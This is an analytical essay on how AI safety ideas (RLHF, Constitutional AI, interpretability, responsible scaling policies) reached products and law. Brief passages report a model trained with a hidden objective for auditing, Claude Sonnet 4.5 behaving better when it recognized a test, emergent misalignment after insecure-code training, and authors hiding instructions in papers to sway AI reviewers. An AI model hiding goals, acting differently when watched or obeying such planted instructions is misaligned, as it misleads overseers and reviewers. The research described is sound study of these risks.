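Universities had noticed RLHF before ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2017, years before any product used the method, and built on a long line of earlier research. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, described an agent that learns to predict a human trainer's approval and then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. With a trainer's help, the agent was clearing more than 50 lines of Tetris per game by its third game. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) showed that people without programming skills could train such agents, and cited earlier work in which people taught robotic and simulated dogs with a method borrowed from animal training.

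Unlike in RLHF, TAMER's trainers give approval or disapproval instead of comparing two outputs, and its agent tries to win the trainer's immediate approval instead of trying to maximize total reward over time. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged closer forerunners, writing that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. They described their main contribution as making human feedback work with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, on much more complex behaviour.

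Academics also took up the 2017 work before it reached a product. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presents learning from human preferences as one of several established ways for people to guide an agent and discusses Christiano and colleagues' method. In autumn 2019, a course at UT Austin taught TAMER.

The conference paper on InstructGPT and the more specialized courses came later. NeurIPS published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* in 2022, after OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2022), which included learning from human preferences, began before ChatGPT came out. A year later, Stanford introduced *CS329H* (Koyejo, 2023), a course devoted to machine learning from human preferences that now has a textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*.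 Lambert's textbook has been online since April 2025. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, a course on AI alignment that covers both human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, uses linked readings instead of a textbook.

| Date | Universities and conferences | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Knox and Stone publish TAMER | |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues' paper appears at NeurIPS | |
| 2019 | A survey covers the method, and UT Austin teaches TAMER | |
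| January 2022 | | InstructGPT becomes OpenAI's default |
| Autumn 2022 | Utah teaches human-AI alignment, and NeurIPS publishes the InstructGPT paper | ChatGPT comes out in November |
| Autumn 2023 | Stanford teaches machine learning from human preferences | |
| April 2025 | Lambert's textbook appears online | |

Secrecy probably delayed the textbooks. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that very little information about reward models was public, even though people often credited them with the success of RLHF. There were few descriptions of how companies trained or tested them, and few open models to study. Lambert later said one purpose of his textbook was to explain research that is "often hidden within large technology companies".

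RLHF is therefore a case of missed influence only if the milestone is a specialized course or a textbook. Using Lambert's textbook would date the influence about three years too late, but outsiders could already see the method at NeurIPS in 2017. The NeurIPS paper probably did little to bring RLHF into OpenAI's products, because the people who developed the method further already worked there or joined later. Leike, for example, was at DeepMind in 2017 and was one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team by 2022. Universities had supplied many of the method's ideas, but OpenAI's staff didn't need the field to have a journal or a professorship to use it.

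### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI reached a product even faster. Anthropic researchers developed it to reduce the need for human judgments of which answers are harmful. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle from a written "constitution" and rewrites it, and the developers train the model to produce the rewritten version. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits the constitution, and the developers use these choices instead of human comparisons about harm to train the reward model.

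Bai and colleagues described the method in a preprint, *Constitutional AI*, in December 2022. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, after testing it with other companies for some months, and later published the principles behind it. The research and the product therefore developed more or less together, which left hardly any time for an academic milestone specific to Constitutional AI before the release. Lambert's textbook now gives the method its own section.

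The speed is partly misleading because Constitutional AI modifies RLHF. Anthropic could use the method at once because earlier work had already established how to fit a reward model and train with it. Counting from the preprint measures only the time needed to adapt a working technique, which is much shorter than the time needed to develop one.

### Whether use in products is a safety payoff

RLHF clearly influenced how developers train models, but that doesn't show that it made AI safer. InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made up facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of bias. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier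 to misuse, because it may also follow harmful instructions.

Christiano defends RLHF mainly as preparation for harder problems. He never expected it to be a complete solution, since people will struggle to judge the consequences of what very capable systems do, and a system might behave well until it can cause serious harm. But he thinks researchers can't work productively on these problems until somebody has put the basic solution into practice. More ambitious proposals need many of the same parts. Debate, for example, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also depends on learning from costly human judgments. If Christiano is right, much of the safety benefit of RLHF comes after its use in products and depends on whether these later methods work.

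Critics argue that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. A commenter on Christiano's post said RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT's success equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a chatbot anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't realized how good language models already were. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually.

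Their estimates, none of which came from measurements, were closer than the argument suggested. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very capable AI by one to four weeks. He also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days. The commenter still expected the extra money to do more harm than average, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI.

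The main disagreement is about how well companies could have done without RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues' results give the critics some support. InstructGPT beat what appears to be a model trained only on human demonstrations 73 percent of the time, so RLHF made a noticeable difference. That doesn't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it. The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly at launch that he considered it unviable as a product. However, his claim that Microsoft trained it without RLHF rested on another forum user's guess.

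Christiano's reply also weakens the case for RLHF as an example of influence. If imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little to speed up AI, but it also made less difference to what products do. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and in a different way matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. That seems right, but it means a funder can't treat the date of a product launch as the date of a safety benefit without also arguing that the net effect was good.

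### Which safety research companies have reason to do

RLHF had an unusual advantage over other safety techniques because it made the product better. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied how much such incentives might explain what companies research. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving human feedback, 24 percent about mechanistic interpretability, 13 percent about robustness (making models behave acceptably on unusual inputs) and 11 percent about safety evaluations. No other category exceeded 4 percent. They found no papers on risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

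Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. RLHF does all three to some extent. It makes embarrassing or unlawful answers less likely, but its largest benefit is making models more helpful. Debate has a similar aim but is much further from practical use, so the researchers expected companies to give it less attention. Research on preventing AI systems from seeking power could make a product less valuable, since customers may want a system that pursues goals persistently.

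The case for interpretability was less direct. Few customers would notice progress, though it might help a company recruit technical staff. Understanding its models well could help a company comply with rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but progress might also encourage governments to introduce those rules. Better understanding could eventually lead to better models, though nobody could tell how. Delaney and colleagues noted that the interpretability research might instead reflect Anthropic's particular values and history, since Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 or 19 papers (they give both totals).

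These incentives also affect what outsiders can see. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, while robustness research can help attackers and research that makes models more capable can help competitors. They also thought interpretability suited universities well, because much of it doesn't require the largest models and it leads easily to papers. A subject like that can reach academic milestones quickly without having much effect on products. Conversely, a company may use a commercially valuable technique widely but publish very little about it.

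These incentives help explain what companies did in those years, but they have not predicted everything since. Delaney and colleagues thought research on model organisms might progress slowly without outside support, because companies had little reason to do it. Yet in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which they deliberately trained a model with a hidden flaw. The company needed such a model to test its auditing methods.

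### From web articles to interpretability workshops

Mechanistic interpretability had unusual academic beginnings. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI started the "Circuits" series in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal with interactive diagrams. Distill stopped publishing the next year. Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, whose researchers began the *Transformer Circuits* articles on their own website in December 2021. No journal peer-reviewed these articles, but many other researchers built on them. ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and NeurIPS hosted one in 2025.

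The early sequence therefore resembles missed influence, because articles on a company's website changed what other researchers studied before the field had a workshop at a major conference. The difference is that the articles weren't known to have changed any product. The best-known results around 2024 came from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as a place or an error in computer code.

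Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features related to deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in one of the company's models. Turning some features up or down changed how the model behaved. The researchers acknowledged that this showed only that the approach might plausibly be useful for safety, and that significant limitations remained. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the researchers had turned up the corresponding feature. This demonstrated the technique to the public but did not improve safety.

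### The dispute over whether interpretability is useful

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks mechanistic interpretability is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are probably too complex for people to understand by breaking them into parts. They compared models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which scientists often study from the top down. They also argued that years of work on one promising technique after another had produced little of practical value. Hendrycks prefers to look for broad patterns in a model's activity and control those, an approach he helped develop. That is a reason to treat his criticism with some caution, but it doesn't refute the point about practical results.

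By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported disappointing results of its own. In March 2025, it described trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in what users wrote. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on the same team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards solving specific safety problems, with tests to check whether a method helps.

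This was only a partial retreat, since the team kept working on models' internals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had deployed probes, one of the team's simpler methods, in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. The attempt to reverse-engineer models probably deserves little credit for this, because probes are older than the "Circuits" articles and a developer can use one without knowing how the model works out its answer. But the deployment does show that a company can use its own research on a model's internal activity in its products.

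Anthropic has used interpretability more directly to test its models. In the study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, four teams looked for a flaw that the researchers had hidden in their model, and three found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data and could only send it messages and read its replies. This suggests that access matters, but the successful teams could also search the training data and test the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed by itself.

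Anthropic then used interpretability in an audit before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the model's system card (the company's report on its tests and risks), researchers found internal representations related to the model recognizing that it was being tested. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Without looking inside the model, the auditors would have found it harder to tell how much of its good behaviour depended on recognizing a test. Anthropic used interpretability again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, partly to investigate why the model behaved strangely in certain situations.

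These audits count as influence because they changed how a developer tests its models before release, but they are weak evidence of a large effect. Anthropic chose the methods, carried out the audits and reported the results itself. It released both models, and it is unclear whether either release would have gone differently without the interpretability work.

In mid-2024, mechanistic interpretability looked much like an empty milestone, with a workshop and a fast-growing literature but no established use in a company's safety decisions. That is no longer true of Anthropic's audits, though it may still be true of much of the published work. If academic milestones normally come before influence, the field may simply have been at an early stage in 2024. RLHF is easier to judge because it was unmistakably used in products before it had a textbook. For interpretability, the most useful evidence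 would be a problem that auditors found by looking inside a model, that ordinary tests had missed, and that led the company to change or delay a release.

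## How nonprofit proposals become company policy and law

Nonprofit researchers have no frontier model of their own, so they can influence AI development only by persuading people elsewhere. Their clearest success so far is the frontier safety policy, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A small nonprofit developed the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and three American states have now passed laws saying the largest developers must have one. There was little academic work on the tests behind these policies when the first company adopted one, but professors later helped persuade governments to act.

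### The first proposal and the first policy

The nonprofit was ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became independent as METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the proposal on 26 September of that year. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. ARC Evals thought a good policy needed five parts:

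- **Limits:** which signs of dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to go further
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early warning signs promptly
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it can't improve the protections quickly
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments

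Suppose a model could help people develop biological weapons. The developer would have to keep users from getting that help and keep thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If it couldn't control what users did with the model, it would have to stop everyone from using it, including its own staff. If it couldn't adequately protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

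ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but hoped they would give the world "practice" for regulation by letting companies find out which tests and procedures worked, so that regulators would have existing examples to start from and experienced people to hire.

Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but by its own account the idea came from the nonprofit, so the publication dates alone give the wrong order of influence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and thanked it for help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities. Companies gain little by crediting others, so these acknowledgements are good evidence of influence.

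Anthropic kept most of the structure and added AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful in practice, and Anthropic placed its own models there. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that the policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

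ARC Evals was not the only influence on Anthropic's policy, which also mentioned emerging government policy. The ARC Evals proposal cited a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, which discussed responsible scaling. It also said that several companies had already promised the White House to test whether their models could replicate themselves. People in companies, nonprofits and governments were evidently discussing similar ideas before anyone published a full policy, and the documents do not record all of those discussions.

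### From one company to twenty signatories

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "Critical Capability Levels". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework, which requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

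The evidence that these companies followed Anthropic is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic followed ARC Evals. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order in which the policies appeared and their similarities make that plausible, but Anthropic is claiming credit for itself. All three companies were also dealing with the same governments, including the British government, which hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and was calling for "responsible capability scaling".

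Governments took the idea to many more companies in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three signatories already had detailed policies, namely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their policies are therefore the most likely models for the commitments, although METR's list doesn't show who drafted the text.

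Four more companies signed later, but by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count among the twelve.

### From company policies to laws

The European Union used the idea to explain how companies could comply with an existing law. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and its July 2025 code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. METR's 2025 survey matches passages of the code to elements of the company policies. Companies that sign the code must, for example, define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the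 model has not reached. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is a version of the rule about stopping.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, as a less strict successor. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics.

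The Legislature explained the origin of this requirement in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It declared that major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It was therefore turning a voluntary practice into a duty, as ARC Evals had hoped. The findings credit the companies and don't mention METR, so a search for the nonprofit's name in the law would miss its influence. Other nonprofits brought the bill to the Legislature. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its source.

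New York's lawmakers then copied much of California's text. They had passed their own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced much of the original with language from California. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ten topics and its finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, but dropped the original bill's rule against deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

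Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the other two laws. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ten topics. SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, making Illinois the first state to require outside checks of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a common template.

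The link between the states is the best documented, because readers can compare the laws line by line. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. But the link only shows that legislators copied one another. Once California had a law, New York and Illinois could adopt its text without anyone there having read the ARC Evals proposal, so the three similar laws don't count as three separate successes for the nonprofit.

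### What the laws kept and left out

METR's 2025 survey checked the twelve company policies for nine elements. Comparing its counts with California's requirements shows which parts of the idea became law.

| Element | Company policies with it, out of 12 | What California requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Describe how they set and assess them |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Describe it |
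| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Describe how they apply them |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | None, but they must describe how they review safeguards before deploying |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | None |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model |
| Accountability | 12 | Describe internal governance and the use of outside assessors |
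| Updates to the policy | 12 | Review it yearly, and publish and justify major changes |

The counts show whether a policy mentions an element, and METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for instance, emphasize risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. METR also has an interest in showing that its idea spread, but it quotes the relevant passages so readers can check.

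The state laws mostly omit the proposed duty to stop. ARC Evals wanted developers to name the point at which they would pause. California requires them to describe how they approach thresholds, but it doesn't set thresholds or require a developer to stop when a model crosses one. A company could comply with very high thresholds and a vague account of what it would do if a model crossed them.

The laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises. All three prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. In New York, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while a voluntary policy has no such penalty. But these amounts are small for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a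 company can avoid them by promising less.

### Whether universities were bypassed

Very little academic literature existed by 2023 on the tests behind these policies, and the count of conference papers from 2019 to 2026 includes only 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations. ARC Evals described the science of evaluating catastrophic risks as very new, and said nobody could be sure that reliable tests were possible. Frontier safety policies are therefore a clear case of influence that academic milestones miss, since a company adopted one well before the underlying research had any academic standing.

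University researchers still contributed. ARC Evals relied on two 2023 papers for its claim that language models might make biological weapons easier to build, one by Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford and the other by a group including Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Academics also helped make the general case for such tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 preprint led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. Its 21 authors included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. None of this work had to wait for a journal or a faculty post in evaluations, but some of it came from people universities already employed for other reasons.

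Professors became more prominent once governments were involved. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain. Its interim version came out days before the Seoul summit, and the full report followed in January 2025. The report reviews evidence about AI's capabilities and risks without recommending policies, so it can't have been the source of responsible scaling, but it could give officials a reason to believe that the risks were serious enough to need a policy. Bengio also helped chair the safety and security part of the EU code, as did Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna. Nonprofit staff took part too, including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), who was a vice-chair.

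California is the clearest example of an idea coming from one source and gaining acceptance through the authority of another. SB 1047 would already have required developers to write safety protocols. Bengio, Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked Li and others to advise him on what to do instead. She led the resulting working group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favoured transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

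SB 53 changed after that report. The Legislature's analysis attributes the duty to publish safety frameworks to Assembly amendments dated 5 September 2025. The law's findings cite both the working group and its report, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) concludes that the law adopts key elements of the report. Companies had already been publishing safety frameworks for almost two years, but the professors probably made it easier for a governor who had vetoed one AI safety bill to sign another.

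It is hard to tell how much easier the report made it for Newsom to sign SB 53. The bill was milder than SB 1047, and Anthropic, which already published a framework, endorsed it, so Newsom might have signed it without any report. Eminent professors had supported SB 1047 too, but that was not enough to save it, and Newsom could choose which professors to ask. Their authority seems to have helped most when it supported a bill that the governor and some of the industry could accept.

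Responsible scaling came mostly from outside universities, but universities supplied much of the authority behind the laws, based on milestones in other fields. Bengio is famous for his work on neural networks and Li for her work on computer vision, and neither needed a professorship in AI safety for a government to listen. Anyone who waited for dangerous-capability evaluations to get their own journal or degree course would have missed their influence. Academic standing still seems to have mattered, since Newsom turned to a dean and a Stanford professor.

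### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

The idea had spread widely by early 2026, but Anthropic, its first adopter, then weakened the most demanding part. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge not to train or deploy models without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. The company had reaffirmed that pledge, which it called its core commitment, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals with the framing and language of its 2023 proposal, led the work on version 3.0.

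Anthropic mainly argued that one company can't keep the risk low alone. If it stopped to build better safeguards and its competitors didn't, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It also expected the later safeguards to be extremely hard to provide. RAND, a research institute, had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped for government help by the time models became this capable, but found that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first.

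Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the result as evidence to show other companies and governments that they needed to act. In practice, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. ARC Evals had warned of this problem in 2023. Companies had adopted safety policies despite the shortage of academic papers on evaluations, but that shortage reflected a weakness in the science that later made the policies hard to apply.

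Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it moved stronger security against theft by states into the recommendations. It also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

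*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, is the most detailed outside assessment. They think dropping its pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies deployment would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The new reports still depend heavily on Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

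Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy could also have tempted the company to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it might have required very costly safeguards or a pause. They were more critical of Anthropic on regulation, arguing that if the problem really is that companies can't act alone, it should push harder for strong rules that bind everyone.

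People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second broadened this exception considerably. They fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

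The ARC Evals proposal also contained an exception under which a developer might continue scaling if the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high, but only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Version 3.0 is closer to that exception than to an unconditional promise to pause. However, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals lacked them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

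Anthropic's rewrite of its policy limits the influence one can attribute to responsible scaling, but some remains. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These are changes in what a developer does, though the evidence is the company's own account. Eight of the twelve company policies in METR's survey had conditions for halting development, but that count includes Anthropic's old policy and is now out of date. Measuring influence by the number of companies with a policy would have missed the rewrite, because Anthropic still has one.

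California's law was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but it did not prevent it. The law allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The penalties therefore apply to the commitments in that document, which need not include everything in the better-known policy.

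## How work published outside journals is checked and noticed

The ARC Evals proposal and the company policies that followed it influenced companies without first appearing in a journal. Work published this way can get careful criticism, sometimes very quickly, but the criticism is uneven, and researchers outside the author's circle may never notice the work. The Alignment Journal, apparently the first journal devoted to alignment, opened to all authors only in October 2026. Its editors reject tests of what models can do unless they come with a theoretical advance, which probably rules out most of the tests that companies use.

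### Four routes to readers

| Route | Wait before others can read it | Who can comment | How authors correct errors | Presence in citation databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | About three months at the fastest conferences | A few reviewers, before publication | They revise before publication and issue formal corrections afterwards | Good, after a delay |
| Preprint | Usually days | Anyone, though mostly on other sites | They post a new version | Usually good |
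| Company web article | As long as the company takes to approve it | Colleagues beforehand, outsiders afterwards | They edit the page or add a note | Patchy |
| Forum post | None | Other users, in public | They edit the post, and the objections stay underneath | Probably poor |

A major reason to avoid journals and conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety research organization FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's biggest papers on Twitter before it starts. Acceptance still shows that a few reviewers approved of those papers, but it doesn't introduce them to most readers.

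Those reviewers may not be the best people to judge it. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes papers from a yearly conference, announced in October that it would start accepting papers all year. The organizers used to assign all the reviewers at once, so they had to choose people who were available, not necessarily people who knew the subject. A single decision date also left no time for papers that needed more discussion. Transformer reports that some overworked academics delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this, and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model.

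On a forum, the reviewers are whoever chooses to comment. The Alignment Forum's moderators say that even working on alignment professionally isn't enough for membership. The people planning the Alignment Journal thought that a few papers published online get deep scrutiny, but that all but the most popular work often lacks thorough expert review.

A dispute about arXiv, the main preprint site, shows how correction works on a forum. A LessWrong user urged others to put their posts on arXiv and wrote that this could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF. Another user objected that this was false in practice because arXiv's moderators expect something that looks like a research paper. The first user pointed out that the post already warned of this and linked to the objections. The critic partly accepted this but still wanted the post to make clear which kinds of posts the claim covered. Readers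 could follow the whole exchange, which a journal would normally keep private, but no editor decided who was right.

Companies can publish as fast as forum users. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* describes reports that OpenAI released on 16 September 2026 about unexpected behaviour during training or testing. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". It had often waited until it had several cases to report together or a new model to release. It now plans to publish such cases sooner, even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. Outsiders will learn of problems earlier, but the company will still decide what counts as a problem.

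A single piece of research can take several of these routes. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, in a project led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, posted a preprint on what they called emergent misalignment. They had trained an OpenAI model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI researchers published a follow-up study that June. The original work appeared at ICML in July 2025 and in the journal *Nature* in January 2026. Dating its influence from the *Nature* publication would be at least seven months too late, because OpenAI researchers had already built on it.

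### What citation databases record

A database can only count citations to work it has on record. Conference papers are easy to find in databases. For their co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched three databases for the abstracts of 49,725 papers from seven conferences and found 97.7 percent of them. They had to leave out the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML because these were not yet in the official proceedings.

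Work published on company websites is easier to miss. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the databases Roytburg and Miller used. An article series such as *Transformer Circuits* can therefore change what many researchers study without appearing in a count of the most influential work.

Forum posts probably do worse, although good figures are hard to find. They don't normally have a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps databases recognize an article and match citations to it. The Alignment Journal plans to get DOIs for its articles and a serial number for itself, because universities expect both. Missing records also affect careers. One LessWrong user warned that people who publish an idea only there will get fewer citations and may see others take the credit.

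### The dispute over writing for academics

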